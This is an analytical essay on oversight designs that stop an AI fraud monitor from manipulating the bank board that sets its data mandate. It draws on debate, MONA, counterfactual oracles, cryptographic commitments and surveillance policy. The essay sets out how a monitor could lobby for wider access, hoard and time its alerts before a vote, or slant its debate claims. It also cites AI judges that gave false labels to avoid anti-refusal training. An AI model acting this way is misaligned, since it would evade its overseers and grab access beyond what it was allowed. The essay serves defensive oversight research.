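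But a form doesn't stop the monitor from choosing what to measure. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) study a persuader who can send only k different messages. One of their examples is a loan officer who decides how thoroughly to investigate a borrower but must report the result as one of the bank's fixed grades. When a decision has two options, two messages serve the persuader as well as an unlimited number would. In the earlier example, the monitor that won a wider mandate 60% of the time needed only "yes" and "no". To prevent this, the board would have to specify how to compute the entry in each box, as well as the box's label.

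Limiting the monitor's possible outputs helps more when the board has several options. Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that access to messages is warranted, 15% for card records, 10% for location data and 55% for no change. It will grant an extension if it is at least 50% sure that that particular extension is warranted. The monitor can then recommend access to messages at most 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the time, card records 30% and location data 20%, and it needs another output to recommend no change. With four possible outputs it can get some extension 90% of the time, with three 70%, and with two only 40%. The drawback is that a board with a two-output form would never receive a recommendation for card records or location data, even when one was warranted.

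Aybas and Turkel also prove that adding one message to a set of k can raise the persuader's success by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can therefore at most triple it, and a twenty-first can add at most about 11%, so slightly shortening a long form achieves little. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) derive an upper limit on what a persuader can gain through a narrow or noisy channel, and show that a persuader facing many similar decisions can come close to that limit by planning its messages for all of them jointly.

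Less frequent reports would reduce the build-up of persuasion. At the rate of fading estimated earlier, the effect would build up to only about 1.4 points with quarterly reports, compared with about 14 with weekly ones. This assumes that a quarterly report is no more persuasive than a weekly one. But the board would learn about new kinds of fraud later.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply a cap to a much more dangerous system, an "oracle" AI that can only answer questions. They assume that it has the goal of escaping and that some possible answer would get it out. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe, such as all messages shorter than the shortest one that could do harm.

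Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. If five bits is the longest safe message, two oracles could together send a harmful ten-bit message by each supplying half. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the questioner to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. The bank would struggle to do this because the monitor reports every week and a fraud may take months to confirm.

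### Separating readers from decision-makers

The bank could send alerts and case details to investigators and give the board only the form. The monitor would then have no direct way to show a vivid case to the board, which decides its mandate.

The monitor could still influence the board through the investigators. A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggested that a hostile AI could write a textbook and successive generations of researchers could each rewrite it for the next, so that fragile manipulation would break along the way. Christiano replied that a textbook able to hijack a reader's mind could also make that reader write a similarly destructive one. At the bank, investigators who have read about dozens of stalled cases might sincerely ask the board for access to messages.

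However, the investigators would have to make the case in their own words and answer questions about it. They would also know things the monitor had left out, for example that a clerk had ignored an alert for a month. Separation should therefore work well against persuasion that depends on phrasing, but less well against a selection of facts that the investigators can't check.

This arrangement also makes the monitor harder to hold to account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a standard definition of accountability, which requires information about conduct, a forum that can demand a justification, and the power to impose consequences. Here the investigators have most of the information and the board has the power, so the board depends on what the investigators choose to pass on.

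### Opposing reports

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The bank could give a second system the same encrypted records and reward it for rebutting the monitor's requests for wider access. If the monitor didn't mention the cheaper check on payments, its opponent would have a reason to find the check and tell the board.

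*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Non-expert human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges after a debate raised accuracy to 65.3%.

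This is encouraging evidence for using opposing reports instead of a lone adviser, although individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Replacing the judges with AI models didn't reliably help. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. It also objects that most of the positive results come from experiments that create an artificial barrier by denying the judge the reference material. The bank's board really can't read the accounts, so these results may apply to it better than to most judges. The bank could also require a zero-knowledge proof for every figure that either system quotes, so that the board would only have to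 judge which figures mattered.

A dishonest debater can still make an argument too complicated to refute by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't find the flaw, even when the opponent knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a protocol in which the opponent only has to assign a probability to each subclaim. The first debater must then say which of these probabilities is wrong and in which direction. This reduces the problem, but the protocol has limitations too.

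Honest debaters still choose which true claims to present and in what order. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that slants its claims slightly to convey information about something the judge was not asked to decide. Small slants don't affect who wins, but the information they convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Having the opponent look for persistent discrepancies across rounds reduces the problem but gives the judge more work. In the bank, a monitor might lose this month's debate about messages fairly and still use its turns to make the board more worried about fraud before the next debate.

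Debate also fails if the two systems share a goal. If both would catch more fraud with access to messages, neither has a reason to mention the cheaper check. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a partial solution for predictions. The bank could ask two systems to forecast fraud losses with and without a wider mandate, and score each only by how much more accurate it was than the other. Steering the board towards the more predictable option would then help both forecasts and give neither an advantage. The paper proves that predictors in such a contest have no incentive to influence which action people take, and that only this kind of zero-sum contest removes that incentive. In a toy experiment, predictors that had already learned to influence outcomes also lost the habit faster under zero-sum training than when the reward for it was taken away.

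It's unclear how well any of this would work with very capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

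### Checking cases the monitor left out

An auditor can counter selective reporting by choosing the cases at random. If the auditor draws ten of last quarter's 40 missed frauds and investigates them fully, the sample has a 99.6% chance of including at least one of the 15 that the cheaper check on payments would have exposed, and on average it will include nearly four. The board would then see that the cheaper check was an alternative, whichever examples the monitor chose to report.

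This takes ten investigations, but it covers only frauds the bank already knows about. Finding frauds that nobody has noticed is much harder. If one account in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 10,000 accounts that the monitor did not flag would contain about one fraud, even if the monitor had missed every fraud. Investigators would have to open thousands of innocent people's records to find it. They could sample more heavily from accounts that a simpler program flagged as suspicious, but they would then miss any fraud that neither program detected.

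Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a related method for questions with no obvious right answer. If an oracle recommends a research project, the funder also supports another project chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The board could grant access to messages for a random tenth of suspicious accounts and compare the results with the other nine-tenths. The board could then rely on a measurement instead of the monitor's argument, but some customers would lose privacy before it knew whether the access was worthwhile.

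### Training that gives no credit for influence

The measures described so far restrict what a monitor can do. Developers can also try to remove its reason for lobbying by changing what they reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later. MONA scores an action only by its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be. If a monitor's report won it access to messages that helped it catch frauds the next year, MONA training would not credit the report for those catches.

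In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

MONA doesn't prevent manipulation in a single step, because the monitor still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of each report. The protection against longer schemes also disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome, multi-step strategies returned. The bank would undo the protection too if it rated each report by the number of frauds caught afterwards.

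A path-specific objective allows a system to plan ahead but ignores benefits that arrive by a forbidden route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. In the bank, the mandate M would be delicate. Developers would score a report d by

U(d, M₀),

where M₀ is the mandate the monitor would have had after a default report d₀, such as a plain table of figures. In the earlier example, a persuasive report cost five catches now and gained an expected 18 later through wider access. With the mandate held at M₀ the 18 vanish, the five remain, and the monitor does better to write the plain report. If the board widened the mandate for reasons of its own, the monitor would still make use of the new data.

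Developers need a realistic simulation to calculate M₀, because experiments alone can't identify such effects over several steps. Removing the incentive also leaves accidental influence in place. In a simulated recommender, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. A board that reads about fraud every week may likewise become more willing to widen the mandate, whatever the monitor's incentives.

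These methods change only what training rewards, so they would do less to stop a monitor from lobbying out of sincere concern. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue strategies that its training never encouraged.

### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle most completely removes the incentive to influence readers, because it earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the board asks it how many million pounds customers will lose to fraud next quarter. Call the true figure F and the oracle's answer o.

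1. The oracle gives its answer to a machine, and the board can't see it yet.
2. The machine makes a random draw. With a small probability, say one in 100, it triggers an erasure, E, after which nobody will ever read the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the machine ends the oracle's run with a reward of zero and only then shows the board the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, the machine waits until the end of the quarter, looks up the real losses, and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)².

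The reward in the last step is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle does best by stating its true expectation. Its expected reward is

−Pr(E) × (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²).

After an erasure, nobody reads o, so the oracle can't change the expected value or variance of F. It can affect only the last term, which is zero when it answers o = E[F | E]. If losses are equally likely to be £8 million or £12 million, it answers 10. An answer of 15, meant to alarm the board, would lower its expected reward after an erasure by 25 and gain it nothing when the board reads it.

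*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram of two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. No path leads from the world with readers to the reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence that world.

The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose results improved when investors saw a good forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without publicity earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for published ones. The error in published forecasts is usually acceptable when the forecast is a warning. If the board reads a forecast of £10 million in losses and prevents half of them, the forecast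 was useful even though it was wrong.

When the bank uses the design for alerts, it misses some real frauds. With 1,000 real frauds and 10,000 false alarms, erasing one alert in 100 would leave about 110 unread, including about ten that concern real frauds. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The incentive then depends on how accurately that model represents a world without readers.

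The oracle can answer only questions that a machine can later score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Likewise, to score a forecast of how many frauds reading the messages would expose, the bank would have to let somebody read messages after an erasure, which is the access in dispute. No machine can score whether catching those frauds is worth the loss of privacy.

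### One bit per account

A stricter design lets the monitor send only one bit per account, and no words. A 1 means an alert and a 0 means none, and the trustees unmask the account after each alert. The monitor can still influence the board by choosing when to send its alerts.

Suppose the monitor finds about 100 suspicious accounts a week, and the board votes on the monitor's budget at the end of week 13. In weeks 9 to 12 the monitor holds back half its alerts, and in week 13 it sends those 200 with the usual 100. The board sees 50 alerts a week for four weeks and then 300, which looks like a sudden rise in suspicious accounts just before the vote. Every alert is accurate, and the proofs verify because the committed model itself produces this delay.

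A random delay blurs the pattern. If a separate program holds each alert for between 0 and 12 weeks, with every whole number equally likely, the expected number that reaches the board in week 13 is

(8 × 100 + 4 × 50 + 300) / 13 = 100,

give or take about ten. To make the board expect 150 a week by the time of the vote, the monitor would have to send 150 every week for a whole quarter, which would mean saving up 650 alerts from earlier. Auditors could detect hoarding on that scale by comparing the dates of payments and alerts.

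An average delay of six weeks would make alerts nearly useless for stopping theft, so the bank should delay only the board's copy and let investigators act at once. The board might still hear that the investigators were overwhelmed in week 13, so the bank would also need to control what the investigators told the board before a vote.

The bank can also set thresholds in advance, such as requiring a same-day alert for any account that scores above 0.9. The monitor could no longer delay an alert after scoring an account, but it could score borderline accounts at 0.89 in quiet weeks and 0.91 before a vote. To prevent this, the bank could run a fresh copy of the model on each account, without the date or any record of earlier alerts. Those copies would miss frauds that show up only across several accounts or at certain times of year.

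Tying the budget to an annual threshold would make timing matter even less. If the budget rises only when investigators confirm 1,000 frauds in a year, a cluster in one week does not change the annual total. However, once the monitor had reached 1,000, it could save later alerts for the following year. A sliding scale, on which each confirmed fraud adds the same small amount to the budget, would remove most of the benefit of waiting. Moving 30 alerts across the year-end would then change the number counted towards each year's budget by about 3%.

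With these changes, the monitor has little influence over the budget through timing. It can still favour some frauds over others, for instance by flagging thefts from well-known charities that newspapers are likely to cover. The bank would have to test the model for this before committing to it.

### The demand for explanations

People may not accept a system that gives no reasons. Most of the bank's alerts concern innocent customers, and some of those customers will ask why the trustees unmasked them. A prose explanation would answer their question, but it would also let the monitor choose its words and facts again, which the one-bit design had prevented.

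Courts have faced a version of this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* recounts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the scores but required written warnings about the program's limitations and barred judges from treating a score as the determining factor. Defendants still can't inspect the program. The paper argues that legitimate authority has to give reasons that the people under it can assess, and an unexplained bit would not meet that standard.

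As a compromise, the bank could use a fixed list of reasons, such as "several payments to an account opened this week". A simple program would pick the reason, and an investigator would check it against the unmasked record before the customer saw it. The experiment with law-school questions suggested that explanations help mainly when people can check them. But a short list may misdescribe why a complex model flagged an account, and the bank would sometimes have to drop an alert that fitted none of the reasons.

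The board will also want an explanation of any proposal to widen the mandate. It could ask an investigator, rather than the monitor, to write that explanation after examining a random sample of missed frauds. Farquhar and colleagues warn that, even in training, letting a system explain an action to its overseer before the overseer rates it can make single-step manipulation more likely.

### Overseers who cannot evaluate the monitor

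All of these measures assume that someone can tell a good result from a bad one. The board has to decide which boxes belong on the form and who won a debate, and the overseer in MONA has to forecast whether a report will be useful. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this assumption weakens as systems become more capable than their overseers. COMPAS was about as accurate as untrained volunteers, so any trained statistician who saw its workings could assess it. The paper claims that for a frontier model, even full access to the weights and training logs is not enough to assess it.

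The paper's evidence is limited because it comes from one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, and those for the most capable systems were also among the newest and weakest institutions. The paper therefore offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but the pattern fits the finding that oversight games work less well as the overseen system grows stronger.

The bank could respond by restricting the monitor to requests that people can evaluate, as MONA does with strategies. The board would refuse any extension that an investigator couldn't justify from a sample of real cases, so it would sometimes refuse a good one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and a system limited to moves that people already understood would probably not have found it. Accepting such mistakes seems reasonable for the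 bank. They would let some frauds continue, but the board could still change the mandate later, whereas approving a bad extension could irreversibly expose the messages of ten million people.

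## Whether the mandate itself can be bound by cryptography

The board is worth persuading because it can change the mandate. Flow governance, the part of structured transparency that concerns who may alter an information flow, therefore matters as much as the design of the reports. The bank could use cryptography to show that every search obeyed the mandate and that nobody changed the mandate in secret. It is much harder to use cryptography to stop the board from approving a bad change.

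### Making a mandate checkable

Suppose the bank writes its mandate as a program R, which takes a proposed search q and returns 1 if the search is allowed and 0 if it isn't. The bank publishes a commitment to the rule, c = H(R, t), and a commitment to each search, e = H(q, u), where H is the hash function and t and u are random strings. For every search, the operator then proves in zero knowledge that it knows values for which

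H(R, t) = c, H(q, u) = e and R(q) = 1.

The public learns that a search took place and that the committed rule allowed it, but not whom it concerned. To amend the mandate, the board signs a new commitment and enters it in the log. The trustees' software can refuse to unlock data for any program whose hash lacks the required signatures or has been in the log for less than a set time.

The hash chain described earlier exposes edits to old entries, but a dishonest operator could keep two chains and show one to the auditor and the other to the board. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency logs, describes the usual remedy. The log's server hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains, and signs that root. Readers can compare signed roots to check that they have all seen the same log. They can also check that a newer version of the log contains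 everything in the older one, which takes a few dozen hashes at most for a million entries. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

Writing the rule as code also makes reinterpretation easier to detect. People can give a written law a new meaning without changing its text. Section 215, for example, let the US government demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the surveillance court accepted that the word could cover records of nearly everyone's telephone calls. If the mandate had been a committed program, that reading would have required new code and therefore a new hash.

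But many rules can't be written this way. A program can test whether a payment exceeded £10,000, but not whether an officer's suspicion was reasonable. Somebody has to certify that the suspicion was reasonable, and the proof then shows only that a person with the right key certified it. Routine updates could also hide important ones. If the bank retrained its monitor every month and committed to the model and the mandate together, the log would contain twelve new hashes a year, and few readers would notice which of them recorded a change that gave the monitor more data. The bank should commit to the model and the mandate separately.

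### Searching encrypted telephone records

The search of cell-tower records that Garfinkel described comes from an FBI investigation of robbers known as the High Country Bandits. The FBI collected records on about 150,000 phone users. In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) improved a protocol that finds the phone number common to the sets of records without exposing the others. Several agencies must take part, perhaps one from each branch of government.

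1. The records sit in a repository, where each phone number has a layer of encryption for every agency. This encryption, called ElGamal, is randomised, so two encrypted copies of the same number look different and nobody can match them.
2. Each agency in turn removes its ElGamal layer and adds a layer of Pohlig–Hellman encryption, which raises a number m to a secret power modulo a large prime. If three agencies use the powers a, b and c, the result is m^(abc), whatever order they work in.
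3. Identical phone numbers now look identical, so the agencies can count how many appear in all the sets without being able to read any of them.
4. If there are more matches than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results. Otherwise the agencies decrypt the matches and nothing else.

With 150,000 records, this took 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for the original version.

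Segal and colleagues also designed a protocol for contact chaining, which uses records of who called whom to find a suspect's associates. The agencies first agree on a warrant (x, k, d), where x is the suspect's number and k is how many calls away from x the search may go. The limit d stops the search from passing through phones with too many contacts. Without it, a suspect's call to a pizza place would bring everyone else who had called to order there into the search.

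The agencies encrypt the suspect's phone number, x, and send it to the suspect's phone company. The company returns x encrypted for the agencies, along with each of x's contacts encrypted for that contact's own phone company. The agencies forward each encrypted contact to that company, which responds in the same way, until the search reaches contacts k steps from x. A company answers only requests signed by every agency. The agencies can't read the resulting list, but they can compare it with another encrypted list, such as the phones near a crime, and decrypt only the numbers on both. In a test on data from a Slovakian social network, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted entries took under two minutes.

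The phone companies can check which of their customers' numbers they handed over, and each agency can count the warrants. Segal and colleagues insist that the procedure must be unclassified, so the public can read it but has to trust that the participants follow it. The privacy guarantee fails if all the agencies collude, or if a phone company colludes with one of them.

The protocol also doesn't determine what a reasonable warrant is. If each person has 30 contacts, a search with k = 2 covers about 900 people and one with k = 3 about 27,000, and the cryptography enforces either limit equally well. The NSA's telephone programme allowed three steps until January 2014, when President Obama cut the limit to two, and a later president could have raised it again.

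### Secret rules and secret orders

Sometimes an agency has a reason to keep the rule secret as well as the search. Joshua Kroll's work on accountable algorithms, which Garfinkel cites, deals with rules that an overseer has approved but the public can't see. The agency commits to the rule and then proves, for each decision, that the outcome follows from the committed rule and the committed facts of the case. It can also prove a formal property of the rule, such as that the selection of travellers for a search never uses their religion. The public can verify that the rule stayed the same and has that property, but it has to trust that the facts were true and that the overseer was right to approve the rule.

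Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, consider a harder case, in which the law itself is secret. The government places commitments to its laws and its records on a public ledger, and proves in zero knowledge that the records comply with the laws. Goldwasser and Park say the scheme could run directly on Ethereum, a public blockchain that can execute programs. People could verify that officials didn't write the law afterwards to excuse their actions. But the government could also produce valid proofs under a secret law that permitted everything, so citizens would still have to trust whoever wrote the law.

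Secret court orders are a more promising use, because a judge has examined each one and most need to stay secret only for a time. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to what they did and prove in zero knowledge that their actions were consistent, for example that an agency's request matched the judge's order. The courts use multi-party computation to publish totals without revealing any individual judge's figures. Frankle and colleagues found that the tools ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal courts.

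If a court later releases an order, anyone can check it against the commitment, and according to MIT News, the public could also see if the court refused to release one. The public still has to trust that the judge was right to grant the order and that officials recorded every order. To hide an order, the judge, the agency and the company would probably all have to leave it out. In 2018 the system was a proof of concept, and the team was exploring a prototype with particular federal judges, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

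### Apple's list of forbidden images

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded from iPhones to iCloud. Child-safety organisations would supply hashes of the images. Apple used a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures the same code, so that resizing a picture wouldn't hide it.

Each phone would store an encrypted copy of the list that its owner couldn't read. When the phone uploaded a photo, it would attach an encrypted voucher. Private set intersection would hide from the phone whether the photo matched, and would hide from Apple all information about photos that didn't match. Each matching voucher would contain one share of a key. Apple would need about 30 matches to have enough shares to see low-resolution copies of the matching photos, which its staff would check before reporting the account.

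The matching and the threshold had cryptographic guarantees, but the choice of images was a policy decision. The protocol would have worked just as well with a list of protest posters. EFF argued that Apple would need to change very little to search for other kinds of content, and that governments would demand it. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned that others could easily repurpose Apple's for surveillance and censorship. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts other security researchers' argument that scanning on the device amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's phones.

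Apple replied that it would refuse any government demand to add other images. It also said it would include only hashes supplied by at least two organisations in different countries, ship the same list to every phone, and publish a hash of the list so that people could check their copy against it. The promise to refuse depended on Apple's willingness to defy a government. The other measures were stronger because one government acting alone would have found it hard to add an image, and a special list for one dissident's phone would not have matched the published hash. But people could not tell from the published hash what was on the list, and they couldn't inspect the images because they are illegal to possess.

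Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 its head of user privacy explained the decision with arguments much like the critics', saying that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and demands for more.

Mayer and Kulshrestha later worked with Sarah Scheffler on *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), which describes ways for the public to check such a list. Outside groups can jointly certify the list, and every phone can confirm their approval. The operator can also prove that a particular lawful image is absent, and users eventually learn of any false match that exposed their photos. The proof of absence would address a fear that the list includes, say, a famous photograph of a protest, but only if somebody thinks to ask about that photograph. For all other images, the public depends on the groups that certify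 the list.

### The EU's message-scanning rules

The European Union has been arguing over a similar mandate since 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. A temporary exemption from privacy law had let companies such as Google and Meta scan messages voluntarily, but it expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the member states couldn't agree on an extension.

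In July the EU revived the exemption until April 2028. According to KOSMO's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages even before the phone encrypts them. That rules out scanning them on the device, which the old version had not expressly excluded.

The permanent rules were still unsettled at the start of December 2026. A sixth round of political talks had ended in September without agreement on private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and to specific users, with advance approval from a judge. At least nine member states wanted to let companies look for new images and for grooming, where an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes.

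In a leaked paper of 27 November, Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of member states, proposed making the voluntary exemption permanent. It also offered detection orders against individual users or parts of a service, supposedly as a concession to the Parliament, according to heise online's *Chat scanning*. The German Bar Association warned that Ireland also wanted to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme, which could allow scanning on the device again. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the final round of talks was due on 8 December. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) thought it far from certain that the two sides would agree by then.

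In a letter, more than 600 scientists urged the EU to limit scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority. They argued that nobody can yet build a detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse (*Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning*).

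End-to-end encryption constrains scanning mandates because a company can't scan messages it can't read, whatever the law allows. But this moved the dispute to scanning on the phone, where the text is still readable. A cryptographic limit on one route to the data can therefore lead people to ask for another.

### Supermajorities, delays and expiry dates

On 9 July 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favor of rejecting the member states' version of the temporary exemption, but the motion failed because it needed an absolute majority of 360. A high voting threshold favors the outcome that takes effect if the vote fails, which in this case was more scanning. The bank should therefore require a supermajority to widen the mandate and only a simple majority to narrow it.

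In the earlier example, where each of five board members had a 48% chance of being persuaded, requiring four votes instead of three would cut the chance of approval from 46% to 16%. But the board would also reject more justified requests. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a justified request, it would pass 94% of the time with three votes required, but only 74% of the time with four.

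The bank could also require a second vote 13 weeks after the first. If persuasion fades by about 4% a week, a little over half of its effect would remain by then. The monitor's weekly reports could restore the rest, so the main benefit of the delay would be to give an auditor time to investigate a sample of missed frauds. Some requests can't wait 13 weeks, so the board would also need to allow urgent exceptions, each limited to one account and lapsing within days.

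Automatic expiry has a mixed record. Congress twice extended Section 215 without amending it, while the EU's exemption lapsed and came back narrower. The Parliament could refuse an extension, and a majority of its members were willing to let the exemption lapse rather than renew it unconditionally. As a result, companies had no legal basis for scanning for nearly four months.

After the Parliament's negotiators refused, the Council apparently considered bypassing them, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The Irish presidency denied contacting the leaders of the Parliament's political groups.

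For the bank, expiry would be most useful if it triggered an independent review. If the six extensions in the persuasion example (three justified and three unjustified) all expired after a year, and the board renewed only those that passed a review with 80% accuracy, it would renew on average 2.4 justified and 0.6 unjustified extensions. If the board instead relied on the monitor's account of how well the extensions had worked, it might renew all six.

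The trustees could enforce an expiry date by deleting the keys for the extra data. Deletion would be much stronger than a promise to stop looking, but no proof can show that nobody kept a copy of a key.

Another option is to make each use of a power laborious and hard to hide. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a system in which police can unlock a suspect's phone only with the help of other phones that the suspect's phone chooses at random. Officers have to find those phones and ask their owners to take part. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler reason that a rich agency can cover a financial cost by raising its budget, but can't ask thousands of strangers for help without the public noticing. The bank could similarly require a random panel of customers to approve each extension. The monitor could still influence the panel through its reports, but the panel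 would have more reason than the board to care about customers' privacy.

### A rule nobody can change

The strictest amendment rule is to allow no amendments. If nothing the board reads can change the mandate, the monitor's score gives it no incentive to lobby the board. A monitor that sincerely wanted to help fraud victims would also have nothing to gain by slanting its reports to the board. An unchangeable rule would bind future boards too, including one that took office while people were still frightened by a huge theft.

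But the people who write the rule will make mistakes. A bug might flag everyone who donates to a particular charity. The trustees would then receive those names every week, and nobody could correct the program. Fraudsters would also learn what the rule missed and could keep exploiting the same gaps, since the rule would never change.

The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain whose rules were written as a program that nobody was supposed to be able to alter. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in the program and took about $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to change the blockchain itself to return the money, so the fund's rules held only as long as enough people chose not to override them.

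The bank's board could escape the limit even more easily by switching the monitor off and commissioning another with a wider mandate. An irrevocable limit has to remove something that the replacement would need. If the bank deletes old messages, or customers encrypt them with keys that only they hold, no board can give those messages to any monitor. This prevents access only to data that already exists, because a later board could insist that customers use a messaging service the bank can read.

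It therefore seems best to keep irrevocable limits for a few harms that nobody could undo, such as exposing years of old messages, and to let the board correct everything else under rules that make the mandate slower to widen than to narrow. For changes under those rules, cryptography mainly makes them visible and delays them. A large enough majority can still approve a terrible mandate, and the proofs will show only that the monitor followed it faithfully.

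Visibility may achieve little unless someone has both a duty to look and the power to object. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where accountability weakened after the government replaced formal audits with a requirement to publish data. The bank should therefore name an auditor who must examine every new log entry and can suspend an amendment until the board answers questions about it. Even a sealed entry could prompt such questions. If the surveillance court had published a commitment to its 2006 order on telephone records, people would have known seven years before Snowden's leak that the court had approved something, though not what.

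## Collusion between a monitor and those who hold the keys

The bank's rule that any three of five trustees can reveal an account holder's name relies on the trustees deciding separately. A scheme with n key holders and threshold t keeps its secret only while fewer than t of them collude. This is an assumption about how people and institutions behave, which no theorem can prove.

Suppose the monitor flags an account whose only unusual feature is regular donations to a protest group. Three trustees might wrongly release the account holder's name for any of several reasons. They might knowingly cooperate with the monitor, perhaps in return for something. Someone might deceive them into thinking they are naming a suspected thief. Or they might know whose name it is and sincerely believe, after reading the monitor's case, that releasing it is right.

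Trustees collude in the everyday sense only when they cooperate knowingly, but their computers produce the same three partial decryptions whether or not they know what they are doing. Penalties might deter a corrupt trustee but would do little for a deceived one, who needs a more trustworthy screen.

### What independence is worth

Suppose each trustee has a 0.1 probability of wrongly agreeing to an improper request. If they decide independently, the probability that at least three agree is

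10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. If one argument moves all five or none, the figure is 10%, almost twelve times as high. Requiring all five trustees would cut the independent figure to 0.001% and leave the other at 10%.

Even a little correlation between the trustees' decisions matters. If one improper request in ten contains an argument that all the trustees respond to in the same way, and they judge the rest independently, the overall chance of release is about 1.8%, twice what it would be if they judged every request independently. Small chances also add up when a refusal has no consequences. Over 100 improper requests, even fully independent trustees would have a 58% chance of approving at least one. The bank should therefore log refusals as well as approvals, and investigate when refusals accumulate.

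The bank might use AI systems as trustees, since reading thousands of alerts is tedious. If all five ran on the same model, they would share its weaknesses. Suppose a certain argument has a 0.9 probability of persuading each copy. Even if the copies chose their answers randomly and independently, it would persuade at least three of them 99.1% of the time. Anyone with access to the model could try thousands of phrasings in private and submit only one that worked.

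A monitor built on the same model as the trustees might not need to persuade them, because they could already share its aims. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, Claude Mythos Preview usually gave false labels when accurate ones would have helped train a Claude model not to refuse, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. The choice of transcripts probably widened the gap, but the result is still a reason to use models from different developers.

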